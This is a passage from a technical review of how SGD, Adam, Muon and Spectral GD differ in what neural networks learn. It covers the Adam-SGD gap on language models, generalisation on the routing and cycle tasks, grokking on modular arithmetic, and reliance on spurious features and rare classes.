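| with a different normalisation (LayerNorm) | 7.725 | 7.162 | 7% lower |
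| also with GELU, a smooth version of ReLU | 6.275 | 6.306 | 0.5% higher |
| also with filters that treat each channel separately | 6.071 | 6.791 | 12% higher |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | 16% higher |

SGD's advantage on convolutional networks thus holds for the older design but not the newer one. SGD also beat Adam by about 12% on a small vision transformer trained on the same images. But on a GPT-style language model with 50 million weights, SGD's loss was 8% higher than Adam's. Replacing attention with convolutions widened the gap to 10%, so attention can't be the only cause.

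Which optimizer does better also depends on batch size. With the number of training examples fixed, the advantage generally shifted from SGD to Adam as batches grew, and the shift came at much larger batches for images than for text. In a few cases, the same optimizer stayed ahead throughout. SGD was ahead on the ResNet-50 even with 65,536 images per batch, and Adam was ahead on a model of human DNA even with one sequence per batch.

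### Why SGD struggles with language

SGD may train language models more slowly than Adam because many tokens are rare. A token that is the correct answer in only one of every 10,000 predictions contributes little to the average gradient, so SGD learns it slowly. Rare tokens together account for much of the loss. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified problem, that gradient descent does poorly on rare classes while class frequency doesn't affect sign descent. Learning frequent tokens first resembles the strongest-first order of the linear theory, and here that order makes SGD slow.

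Uneven frequencies don't fully explain Adam's advantage, however. Chenxiang Zhang and colleagues found that SGD was still about 11% behind Adam on human DNA encoded with only five symbols of nearly equal frequency. They also revisited an image task with classes of very unequal size, on which Adam had previously done clearly better. Using a modernised vision transformer and capping the size of the gradient removed about 93% of the gap, even though the classes were still just as unequal.

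In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) point to a limit on SGD's learning rate. Gradients in language models are tiny relative to the weights, so they must be multiplied by a large number to make useful progress. Adam does this by dividing by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients. In a model with 130 million weights, Adam in effect multiplied its averaged gradients by 100 to 10,000 through most of training, while SGD diverged at learning rates above 0.5. On one measurement, SGD finished training only about a fiftieth as far from its starting point as Adam did.

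They traced the limit to two irregularities. Gradients in some layers occasionally spike, especially early in training, and the output weights of common tokens receive much larger gradients than those of rare ones. A learning rate high enough for the rest of the network makes these parts unstable. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) also reports a large gap between ordinary SGD and AdamW. At the best learning rate in its main search, SGD's loss was 46% higher than AdamW's, and higher rates helped only slightly before training diverged.

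### Training language models with SGD

Using smaller batches is one way around the problem. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) found that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform similarly to Adam when batches are small. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tested batches as small as one sequence and used SGD without momentum. In a 30-million-weight model, SGD, Adam and Muon all reached similar losses at the smallest batch size, and the gaps between them widened as batches grew.

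Their explanation is that large batches force an optimizer to take larger steps. The model trained on 600 million tokens in sequences of 512, which allows about 1.2 million steps with one sequence per batch but 286 with 4,096. To cover the same distance in 286 steps, the optimizer must follow each gradient much farther from the point where it was computed. Adam's rescaling and momentum help with that, but they matter less when steps are small.

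In a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512. This is weaker evidence for SGD than it seems, because Marek and colleagues tried four learning rates for SGD but ran AdamW at published default settings, which may have put AdamW at a disadvantage. When they tuned the learning rates of both optimizers on a model with 124 million weights, SGD did slightly worse. Tiny batches also use hardware inefficiently, so they recommend at least several hundred tokens per device, which on a large cluster can mean many millions of tokens per batch.

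Glentis and colleagues kept the large batches and dealt with the irregular gradients directly, by capping the size of each layer's update and, in the output layer, the size of each token's averaged gradient. With both caps, SGD remained stable at learning rates of 100 to 300, but neither cap was enough on its own.

| Model size | Adam | SGD | SGD with both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million weights | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 |
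| 1 billion weights | 2.51 | 3.95 | 2.60 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.21 | 3.48 | 2.26 |

At 7 billion weights, the caps reduced the gap between SGD's and Adam's loss on held-out text from 57% to 2.3%. The caps barely changed the direction of SGD's updates after the unstable early phase, so most of the gap doesn't seem to come from a need to rescale every weight separately. On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, models of this size averaged 57.6% with Adam, 55.2% with capped SGD and 31.9% with ordinary SGD. Adam's model also had the lowest loss, so we can't tell from these scores which optimizer would generalise better at equal loss.

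The gap can disappear in later stages of training. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compared the optimizers in reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. SGD matched AdamW and often beat it, even without momentum.

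## When does SGD find a shared rule that Muon misses?

One rule can often solve several related problems, but a network with enough weights can also learn each problem separately. Dragutinović and colleagues built two small tasks of this kind. In both, SGD found the shared rule, while Spectral GD or Muon fitted the training data without it. The result depends heavily on the network's design, and experiments on modular arithmetic suggest the opposite. Almost all of this evidence comes from small controlled experiments, supported by theory for simplified networks.

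### The routing task

The routing task imitates a network that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. The network must translate the numbers 1 to 4 from any of seven input domains into any of seven output domains. Each input domain represents the four numbers with its own set of four perpendicular vectors. The correct output for each number is a fixed list of seven values, which is the same in every output domain.

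Each input domain has its own encoder, a matrix that turns its code into 64 numbers. Each output domain has its own decoder, which turns 64 numbers into seven. All domains share a single 64-by-64 hidden layer between the encoders and decoders. The whole network is linear. An example that goes from input domain 2 to output domain 3 uses only encoder 2, the hidden layer and decoder 3.

Training covers 14 of the 49 possible pairings of input and output domains. Input domain 1 occurs only with output domains 1 and 2, input domain 2 only with 2 and 3, and so on up to input domain 7, which occurs only with 7 and 1. Each batch contains one example from each of the 14 pairings, with the number drawn at random, and the loss is squared error.

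A network can fit these pairings in two ways. The encoders can all map their codes to the same four directions of the hidden layer, which all the decoders read. Pairings that never occurred in training then work too, because their encoders and decoders already share a code. Or the encoders can map their 28 code vectors to 28 different directions, and the hidden layer can connect each direction only to the two decoders it was trained with. This also gives zero training error, but the other five decoders receive nothing useful.

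The networks trained with SGD and Spectral GD both fitted the training pairings perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the correct outputs for the unseen pairings. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, one direction for each number, while the Spectral GD network's hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

### Why shared pathways grow faster under GD

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, introduced this task and explained why GD favours the common code. A weight matrix's gradient sums the contributions of all the examples that use it. Every example therefore strengthens a pathway through the hidden layer that serves all the pairings, while a pathway that serves only one pairing grows only from that pairing's examples. The shared pathway grows faster and removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown much.

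Their equations make this "pathway counting" precise for the case where training covers all the pairings. Take one component of the data with target strength s. Let p be its strength in an encoder and in a decoder, and h its strength in the hidden layer, so that the pathway as a whole has strength hp². If P pairings share the pathway and there are M domains on each side, then with suitably scaled inputs

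dp/dt = (√P/M²) hp(s − hp²)

dh/dt = (P/M²) p²(s − hp²).

With seven domains, a pathway that serves all 49 pairings has growth factors of 1/7 for p and 1 for h. For a pathway that serves only one pairing, both factors are 1/49. If s = 1 and both strengths start at 0.1, the fully shared pathway reaches half its target at about t = 31. By then, the strengths in a separate pathway have grown only from 0.100 to 0.107, and by itself that pathway would take until about t = 450 to reach half its target.

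Spectral GD gives every direction of a matrix's update the same size, however many pairings contribute to it. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that P then no longer affects the speed of growth, so other conditions, such as the random initial weights, determine which solution it learns. They don't prove this for the routing task. The argument explains why Spectral GD doesn't favor the shared pathway, but not how often it should learn separate ones.

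GD doesn't always find the shared rule either. In a network with ten domains on each side, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen found that GD generalised reliably only when training covered at least about 40% of the pairings. They saw a similar threshold with rotated and rearranged versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. SGD succeeded with only 29% in the newer experiment, so the threshold seems to depend on the set-up. When the initial weights were large, even networks trained with GD fitted the training pairings but failed on the unseen ones.

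### The cycle task

The second experiment used a small transformer trained with full Muon. The model receives a sequence that moves in equal steps, called skips, around a cycle of the numbers 1 to 8, in which 1 follows 8. It must predict each next number.

| Skip | Example sequence | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, … | training |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7, 1, 3, … | training |
| 3 | 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, … | training |
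| −1 | 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, … | training |
| −3 | 3, 8, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6, 3, … | training |
| −2 | 3, 1, 7, 5, 3, … | testing only |

The training set contains skips 1 and 3 in both directions, but skip 2 only forwards. A model that has learned what the skips have in common should also be able to take skip 2 backwards.

The transformer had two attention layers with two softmax heads each. Its only other component was a connection that carried the input past the first layer. Each head's matrices had a rank of up to 12. The initial weights were very small, the loss was the squared error, and each sequence contained 80 numbers. Training lasted 40,000 steps with batches of 512 sequences. SGD used a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.2 in the second layer. The first layer's rate was five times as high because the model didn't learn otherwise. Muon used a learning rate of 0.0003, a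 momentum of 0.95 and no weight decay.

With SGD, the model's loss on skip −2 was nearly as low as on skip 2, while with Muon, the model learned the training skips but did badly on skip −2. SGD's solution was effectively low-rank and relied more on one head than the other, while Muon's used both heads more equally. This fits the theory for linear attention, in which GD learns one head at a time and Spectral GD learns them all together. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that Muon stores related skips in different heads and so never forms a rule that covers them all.

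It is less clear which rule SGD found. On a cycle of eight, every sequence repeats after at most eight steps, whatever its skip, so a model could predict everything after the first eight numbers by copying the number from eight places earlier. This rule also works for every skip. Success on skip −2 therefore shows that the model learned something general, but not that it learned the arithmetic.

### What changes the result

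Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the experiment with many variations. Muon failed in all of them, but SGD's success was fragile.

| Change to the basic set-up | SGD on the unseen skip | Muon on the unseen skip |
|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | fails |
| Leave out skip −1 instead of −2 | succeeds | fails |
| Three or four heads per layer | succeeds | fails |
| Cross-entropy loss | fails | fails |
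| Layer normalisation | fails | fails |
| Added MLP layers | fails | fails |
| Head rank of 8 or 4 | struggles | not reported |
| Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 | not reported | fails |
| Skips introduced in stages | not reported | fails |

With cross-entropy, SGD's loss also eventually exploded. With MLP layers (small fully connected networks placed after the attention layers), the plateaus in its loss disappeared, which suggests that the model no longer learned in stages. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard mean and spread, required a learning rate ten times lower.

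Surprisingly, limiting the rank of the heads made SGD worse at finding its successful solution, even though that solution was effectively low-rank. A preference for low rank that emerges during training evidently differs from a limit on rank from the start.

Adam and AdamW also failed in the basic set-up, so the split on this task is between SGD and the faster optimizers. Muon failed even with only one head per layer, where related skips can't end up in different heads, so their separation can't be the whole explanation. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that the cause in the one-head case may lie closer to the deep linear theory, where Spectral GD learns all the components within a matrix at once.

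They also tried to impose an order of learning on Muon. One schedule began with skips 1 and −1, added 3 and −3 after 10,000 steps, and added 2 after 20,000. Neither this nor three other schedules helped much with skip −2. Controlling the order in which the weights started to learn worked better, at least for AdamW. The value matrix of the first head started first, then the rows of its query and key matrices one at a time, and then the second head. With a learning rate of 0.0004, AdamW did better on the unseen skip than without the schedule, but success varied greatly with the learning rate. They say the method doesn't carry over to Muon because of the orthogonalization.

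These results support the idea that the order in which weights grow matters, since changing that order helped and changing the order of the data didn't. But the one success was unreliable and used a different optimizer, so it is weak evidence for a mechanism in Muon.

### What follows for practical networks

Language models normally use cross-entropy, normalisation and MLP layers, and each of these alone removed SGD's advantage on the cycle task. The experiment shows that the choice of optimizer can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, under conditions that practical models don't meet. It therefore doesn't imply that a language model trained with SGD would learn more general rules than one trained with Muon.

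SGD might regain its advantage with these components under other learning rates or initial weights, so its failures don't prove that it can't succeed. The same caution applies to Muon's failures. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave the question open at larger scale, and that critics could object that the tasks hide part of the data artificially. They reply by asking whether anyone can be sure that the training text of language models has no such gaps.

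Ordinary SGD also trains language models badly, as the comparisons with Adam showed. In *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026), Muon and SGD with momentum both reached about 91.5% accuracy with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. But on a language model with 1.34 billion weights, trained on a billion tokens, Muon reached a perplexity of 25.0 and SGD reached 502.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict. The SGD model missed so much ordinary structure in the text that we can't use it to judge whether SGD's order of learning would help at a competitive loss.

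Batch size may matter too, because Jacobs and Burkholz found that small-batch noise can restore Muon's strongest-first order. The sign rule shows why, since without noise it turns gradients of 0.4 and 0.1 into steps of the same size. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both gradients makes the sign positive about 66% of the time for the larger one and 54% for the smaller. The average steps are then 0.31 and 0.08 of a full step, almost the original ratio of four to one.

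The cycle task had little of this noise. Five skips and eight starting numbers give only 40 different training sequences, so a batch of 512 contains about 13 copies of each, and its gradient is close to the gradient on all the data. Jacobs and Burkholz also expect Muon to learn everything at once when there is so little noise. The routing task had more noise, because each batch contained only 14 of the 56 possible examples, but Spectral GD still failed on it.

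Jacobs and Burkholz tested neither task, but they found that smaller batches lowered the effective rank of networks trained with Muon. In a vision transformer, the effective rank of the attention weights rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. A lower rank doesn't establish that a network has found a shared rule, so running the cycle task with batches of a few sequences would be a more direct test.

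### Muon and grokking

Experiments on grokking seem to contradict the routing and cycle results. In grokking, a network first answers every training question correctly while doing very badly on held-out ones, and only much later does its held-out accuracy rise steeply. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, so with a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. The network sees part of the addition table and must fill in the rest, which it can only do reliably by finding the rule.

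In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025), Tveit and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on such tasks. Muon found the general rule about a third sooner, reaching 95% accuracy on held-out examples after an average of 102.89 passes through the training data, compared with 153.09 for AdamW.

*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) tests which part of Muon is responsible for its grokking. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the addition table. Wang switched off Muon's orthogonalization and its adjustment for matrix shape one at a time, and averaged five runs per version. Because held-out accuracy can collapse after it first rises, Wang also recorded when it passed 95% and stayed there.

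| Update rule | Steps to first reach 95% | Steps to stay above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Muon without the shape adjustment | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Muon without orthogonalization | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Muon's advantage came from orthogonalization, the same operation that removes the simple-first order in linear networks. But Muon was not faster in every setting. On subtraction, it took 8,925 steps and succeeded in four of five runs, while AdamW took 5,850 and succeeded in all five. Without the shape adjustment, Muon took 6,230 steps, still no faster than AdamW. On addition with a learning rate three times as high, the two optimizers first reached 95% at about the same time.

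Muon's stability was also less clear than it appears in the table. In a separate set of four runs at the original learning rate, Muon needed 4,744 steps on average to stay above 95%, compared with 6,044 for AdamW.

The two optimizers reached different general solutions. When the networks first generalised, the largest singular value was about 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. AdamW's network represented the numbers with a few dominant frequencies, whereas Muon's spread them over many. Muon's solution is therefore simpler in weight size, and AdamW's in number of frequencies. So a network can generalise without finding a solution that is simplest in every sense.

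### Orthogonalized updates against SGD

Comparisons with AdamW don't show how SGD would have done, but *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) compares SGD with an update that amounts to Spectral GD. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity, where the label depends on a few hidden positions in a long string of bits. Networks trained with the orthogonalized update generalised after a few passes through the data, while those trained with SGD stagnated for a long time first. In practice, they switch back to SGD once the held-out loss shows grokking, so the method uses information that ordinary training doesn't.

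They explain the difference with a linear classifier that has two inputs. The correct class depends only on the first input, and the second has a very small variance ε. If the second weight starts at a large wrong value, it hardly affects predictions on the training examples, so GD corrects it very slowly. The test examples lie near the true boundary, where the wrong weight changes the answer. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.001, GD needs about 6,900 steps to halve that weight, while an update that moves at the same speed in every direction needs seven. The delay under GD is much shorter if the weight starts close to zero.

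But orthogonalization doesn't always remove the delay. In *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026), ordinary Muon fitted 99% of the training examples within 66 updates but needed 2,320 updates to generalise with a modulus of 103 and 4,520 with a modulus of 107. A version that also uses curvature information needed 290 and 220 updates, respectively. These figures come from one run per modulus.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, followed the delay more closely in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They trained the hidden weights using full-batch orthogonalized updates with weight decay and no momentum. In each of 20 runs on addition modulo 31, the network classified every training pair correctly throughout updates 4,500 to 12,000 and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to over 90%. Updates that move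 all directions equally can therefore find a general rule long after fitting the training data, even without noise from small batches.

### Why the results point in different directions

Part of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared against different optimizers. Tveit and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW, as did Wang. AdamW also failed the cycle task, so Muon can beat AdamW on modular addition and still lose to SGD on the cycle task. But this doesn't explain Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's comparison with SGD.

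The tasks also differ in what they leave out of training. In Wang's experiments, the training set is a random 40% of the table, so each number appears with about 39 different partners in each position. The cycle task leaves out a whole skip, and in the routing task, training pairs each input domain with only two of the seven output domains. Filling random gaps in a table may be easier than extending a rule to a skip or domain pair that never appeared in training.

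Another difference is how much time weight decay has to act. Without it, a network that fits the data exactly under squared error has no gradient left, so more training can't turn separate solutions into a shared one. Weight decay keeps the weights moving, but slowly, over roughly 1/(learning rate × decay strength) steps, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note. If Muon kept its learning rate of 0.0003 in the cycle task, this is about 33,000 steps for a decay of 0.1 and 17,000 for 0.2. Training stopped at 40,000 steps, so Muon might still have found the shared rule with more training.

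The most plausible explanation for the remaining conflict is that the rule lies in directions with strong gradients in some tasks and weak gradients in others. In the routing task, the shared solution receives the strongest gradients, so GD's uneven steps favour it and Spectral GD loses that advantage. In Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's account of grokking, the network generalises only after it learns directions with weak gradients, so equal steps help. The initial weights also fit this pattern. The cycle task starts from tiny weights, so GD can build up a solution in stages, while Kumar and Sankaranarayanan start with a large first layer, and the network must first overcome its influence.

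This explanation is still a conjecture, because the experiments differ in loss, architecture and initial weights. One could test it by training models with SGD, AdamW and Muon on both kinds of task with these held fixed, and measuring how strong the gradients are along the directions that the general solution uses.

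## When does learning the strongest feature first help, and when does it hurt?

If the training data contain a strong feature and a weak one, GD learns the strong one first, while Spectral GD learns both together. Learning the strong feature first should help when the network ought to use it, and hurt when it is spurious or the weak feature matters. Exact theory on small models and controlled experiments on images and text support this view. The largest tests used language models with 160 to 700 million weights.

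### The case against simplicity bias

For several years, researchers mostly studied cases where the simple feature was the wrong one to rely on. The best-known argument is from Shah and colleagues, who showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that networks ignored complex features that were just as predictive as a simple one. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues add that Shah's networks relied on the simple feature even when it was slightly less predictive, and that their margins were still small after training converged.

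Shah and colleagues trained their networks with SGD, so we can't tell from their results whether another optimizer would have done better. *The Rich and the Simple* compares SGD with Adam, first on a problem small enough to analyze exactly.

### A straight boundary and a bent one

Each example in this problem has two informative numbers, x₁ and x₂. In one version, negative examples scatter around (−0.375, 0) and positive examples around either (0.225, 0.3) or (0.225, −0.3), with a spread of 0.1 in every direction. The sign of x₁ is enough to classify most examples. The second number helps less directly, since a value far from zero in either direction suggests a positive example.

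All three centres are equally far from the origin, so the best possible classifier predicts "positive" almost exactly when 2x₁ + |x₂| > 0. This gives a boundary of two lines that meet at an angle, which a two-layer ReLU network can represent.

Vasudeva and colleagues proved that GD with very small steps doesn't find the best boundary. It turns the weights of every neuron towards the x₁ axis, and the network ends up predicting the sign of x₁ alone. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, produces a network that predicts "positive" when 3x₁ + |x₂| is above zero. This boundary is bent like the best one, though not quite as much. A new example at (−0.05, 0.3) is probably positive, because it lies 0.28 from a positive centre and 0.44 from the negative one. GD's network classifies it as negative because x₁ is below zero, while sign descent's network classifies it as positive because 3 × (−0.05)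 + 0.3 = 0.15.

The difference comes from how the two optimizers treat a small entry in the gradient. Suppose a neuron that favours the positive class has weights pointing 10 degrees above the x₁ axis. It responds to nearly all the positive examples. Half of these have x₂ near 0.3 and half near −0.3, so their effects on the second weight almost cancel. According to the paper's formula, the gradient for the second weight is only about 3% of the gradient for the first. GD keeps this proportion, so the weights turn towards the axis. Sign descent changes both weights by the same amount, so they turn towards the diagonal (1, 1). The weights of neurons that start below the axis turn towards (1, −1), and the two groups together produce the bend.

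The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed weights in the second layer. Simulations with 5,000 examples, the usual classification loss and Adam's running averages gave similar boundaries. However, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than GD's across the reported variants. Training on batches of 50 examples instead of all the data at once made Adam's boundary straighter, though not as straight as SGD's.

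### Adam on spurious features

The gap can be much larger when the simple feature is spurious. Researchers usually measure this by grouping test examples by their combination of label and spurious feature, then reporting the accuracy in the worst group. In photographs of birds, one such group is waterbirds on land. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the two optimizers on five datasets with spurious features.

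| Dataset | Feature to learn | Spurious feature | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | negation words | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | toxicity of a comment | mention of a demographic group | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |
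| Dominoes | car or truck | handwritten digit | 0.8% ± 0.4 | 14.2% ± 3.2 |

Adam was ahead on all five datasets, but its lead on Waterbirds and CelebA is smaller than the variation between runs. The large gaps on MultiNLI and CivilComments come from fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained transformer. SGD often trains transformers poorly, and the researchers tried only one learning rate for it, so worse training may explain part of these gaps. On CivilComments, SGD was also 10.7 points behind in accuracy averaged over all the groups.

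Dominoes is easier to interpret because the networks started from random weights and the researchers built the shortcut into the data. Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matches the label, and the digit matches it 95% of the time. SGD's network got almost everything wrong in its worst group, where the digit and photograph disagree. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. So SGD's network had already learned a good deal about how cars and trucks differ, though less than Adam's. It mostly hadn't used this in its predictions before retraining. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, worst-group accuracy before retraining was close to zero for both optimizers.

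Another experiment trained a two-layer network with SGD and with Adam to separate handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s, stopping both at the same training loss. Every training image had a small patch in the corner, red for 0s and green for the others. On test images with the colours swapped, SGD's network scored 66.6% and Adam's 86%. SGD's score is below the roughly 69% that a classifier would get by always answering "1 or 2", if the test images have the usual MNIST proportions. SGD's network also made the same prediction as a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for Adam's.

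Adam can still learn simple features early in training. Vasudeva and colleagues also trained networks on strings of 50 bits, in which one bit matched the label 90% of the time and a complicated function of eight others always matched it. Networks trained with either optimizer learned to use the single bit early. Adam's networks then largely stopped using it and learned the eight-bit function, while SGD's kept using it and learned the function only in part. Test accuracy at comparable loss was 97.9% for Adam and 89.6% for SGD. With PyTorch's default initial weights, the accuracies were much closer, at 97.3% and 95.6%.

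### Colour and shape under Muon

Vasudeva and colleagues used coloured digits to test whether Muon's orthogonalization has a similar benefit. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5, and in 99% of the training images the background was red for one class and green for the other. They compared Muon with normalised SGD and sign descent, which also use momentum and steps of a fixed size. All three soon classified images with the usual colour almost perfectly, but Muon improved much earlier than the other two on images with the opposite colour.

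They also checked which feature was stronger before looking at the optimizers. When they decomposed the training images into independent directions, the directions with the most variation corresponded to colour, and the digit's shape appeared only in weaker ones. From the linear theory, we would therefore expect GD to learn colour first and Muon to learn both at the same time.

The experiment used all the training images at every step, which removes the small-batch noise that can restore a strongest-first order. Shampoo, which approximately orthogonalizes its updates, showed no clear lead over Adam on the same task, so the advantage also isn't specific to orthogonalization.

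On Dominoes, with all the optimizers carefully tuned, Muon beat SGD throughout training, and Adam eventually caught up with Muon. Muon also beat SGD in the worst group on MultiNLI and CelebA. Adam did better than Muon on MultiNLI and about as well on CelebA.

### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues found a case in which the ranking reverses. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST training image, in a different position for each of the ten digits. A network could therefore learn to classify images by the shape of the digit or by the position of the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network separately with SGD, Adam and Muon, in batches of 64 images, then used four test sets to find out which feature it relied on.

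| Test set | What an image of a 7 contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | the digit and the pixel for 7 | 7 |
| Digit only | the digit and no added pixel | 7 |
| Misaligned, scored by digit | the digit and the pixel for 6 | 7 |
| Misaligned, scored by pixel | the digit and the pixel for 6 | 6 |

The last two sets contain identical images. A network can't give both answers to the same image, so its two scores show how much each feature determines its output.

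With a pixel of brightness 1, SGD's network relied on the digit for longer than Muon's. SGD's accuracy was about the same with and without the pixel until its accuracy on digits alone peaked. Muon's two accuracies diverged earlier, so its network was already relying noticeably on the pixel when its accuracy on digits alone peaked. SGD's peak was also higher. By the end of training, SGD's network classified the misaligned images by the digit more often, while Muon's classified them by the pixel. Training for 100 passes through the data instead of 10 didn't change this. Adam also did worse than SGD here.

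As the pixel got brighter, Muon overtook SGD. The same happened when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel.

Dragutinović and colleagues explain the crossover by comparing the two features to the two components of a linear network. A single pixel accounts for little of the variation between images, so the digit starts as the stronger feature and SGD learns it first. Making the pixel ten times brighter multiplies its variance by a hundred. Once the pixel is the stronger feature, SGD learns it before the digit, and Muon does better because it learns both at the same time.

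Their formula for how much a network relies on a feature divides the feature's current strength by either its final strength or the sum of both features' current strengths, whichever is larger. Dividing by the final strength keeps the result at or below 100%, and dividing by the sum makes the features compete. The table applies this formula to the earlier linear example, with components of strengths 4 and 1. It compares the two optimizers at a loss of 2.49, when GD has learned half of the strong component.

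| | Reliance under GD | Reliance under Spectral GD |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 50% | 44% |
| Weak feature | 0.4% | 36% |

GD has the advantage when the digit is the strong feature, because it barely uses the pixel. When the pixel is the strong feature, GD barely uses the digit, while Spectral GD relies on it for 36%.

The linear model doesn't explain why the real networks still disagreed after 100 passes, since in that model GD and Spectral GD end with the same strengths. The networks' last hidden layers contained both features throughout training, and a linear classifier fitted to those layers could recover either one perfectly. The choice of optimizer therefore had a lasting effect on how strongly the networks used features that both had learned.

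Some of the comparisons use peak accuracy on images without the pixel. Finding that peak requires test images without the spurious feature, so someone who doesn't know about the pixel wouldn't know when to stop training.

This experiment separates a feature's simplicity from its strength, which the earlier benchmarks mix together. The pixel is equally simple at every brightness, since the network always has to check a single position. Changing the brightness still changes which optimizer does better, so the result depends on the feature's strength. On Colored-MNIST, the spurious feature is both simple and strong, which makes SGD's bias toward strong features look like a bias toward simple ones.

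Dragutinović and colleagues' result contradicts the earlier work less than they suggest. *The Rich and the Simple* also says that learning simple features can help, particularly on new data from the same source. The pixel experiment shows that it can help even when the data contain a spurious feature.

### Rare classes

A feature can also be weak because the examples that need it are rare. In their theory of imbalanced data, Vasudeva and colleagues give each class its own direction, so that the strength of a direction depends on how common the class is. Suppose three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, their centres have length 1, and the noise has variance 0.125. For a class with share p, the best weight in a one-layer linear model is p/(p + 0.125). Starting from zero with step size η, the weight after t steps is

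Spectral GD: the smaller of ηt and the best weight

GD: the best weight × (1 − (1 − η(p + 0.125))^t).

With a step size of 0.01, these formulas give the following.

| Share of the data | Best weight | Step at which Spectral GD finishes | GD's progress at step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 80 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 71 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 62 | 23% |

As in the two-layer example, Spectral GD finishes learning the weakest component first, and the step counts don't show which method is faster. The counts aren't fully comparable even when GD's steps are normalised, because a normalised step has a total length of 0.01, while Spectral GD moves 0.01 in each of the three directions. Spectral GD's step is therefore about 1.7 times as long.

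Comparing the two at the same overall training loss avoids this problem. Spectral GD reaches a loss of 0.144 at step 62, and GD reaches it after about 370 steps.

| At an overall loss of 0.144 | GD | Spectral GD |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the most common class | 90% | 78% |
| Progress on the rarest class | 70% | 100% |
| Loss on the most common class | 0.103 | 0.144 |
| Loss on the rarest class | 0.225 | 0.146 |

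GD does better on the most common class and Spectral GD on the rarest. If future examples come in the same proportions as in training, the two perform equally well on average. If all classes count equally, Spectral GD has the lower loss.

This advantage is temporary, because the two methods end at the same weights. Under Spectral GD, the loss on the rarest class rises from 0.146 at step 62 to 0.169 at the end. That class's weight has stopped changing by then, but larger weights for the other classes add more noise to the predictions.

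Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that Spectral GD's advantage on the rarest class grows at least in proportion to training time until Spectral GD has learned that class. With the noise level and three classes used here, the simplified theorem applies only if the rarest class makes up less than about 1.7% of the data. It also compares the methods after equal training time, so a comparison at equal loss is still needed.

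### Imbalanced photographs and text

To test the idea on image classifiers, Vasudeva and colleagues cut half of the CIFAR-10 classes from 5,000 training pictures each to 250. They trained a ResNet-18 in batches of 2,048 and again compared Muon with normalised SGD and sign descent, both with momentum. The three optimizers did about equally well on the common classes, but Muon did better on the rare ones, especially early in training. After one pass through the data, the network trained with Muon classified about 20% of the pictures from rare classes correctly, while the other two were below 10%.

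The gap shrank as the class sizes became more equal, and all the optimizers performed similarly when the classes were the same size. This is good evidence that Muon's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from imbalance. On CIFAR-100, with the same 20:1 ratio and a larger network, Muon again did best on the rare classes, but its advantage depended less on the degree of imbalance.

The result also depended on the starting weights. When the network was pretrained on ImageNet, Adam did best on the rare classes of CIFAR-10, followed by Muon and sign descent. Pretraining may have changed which features are strong, though the experiment doesn't test this.

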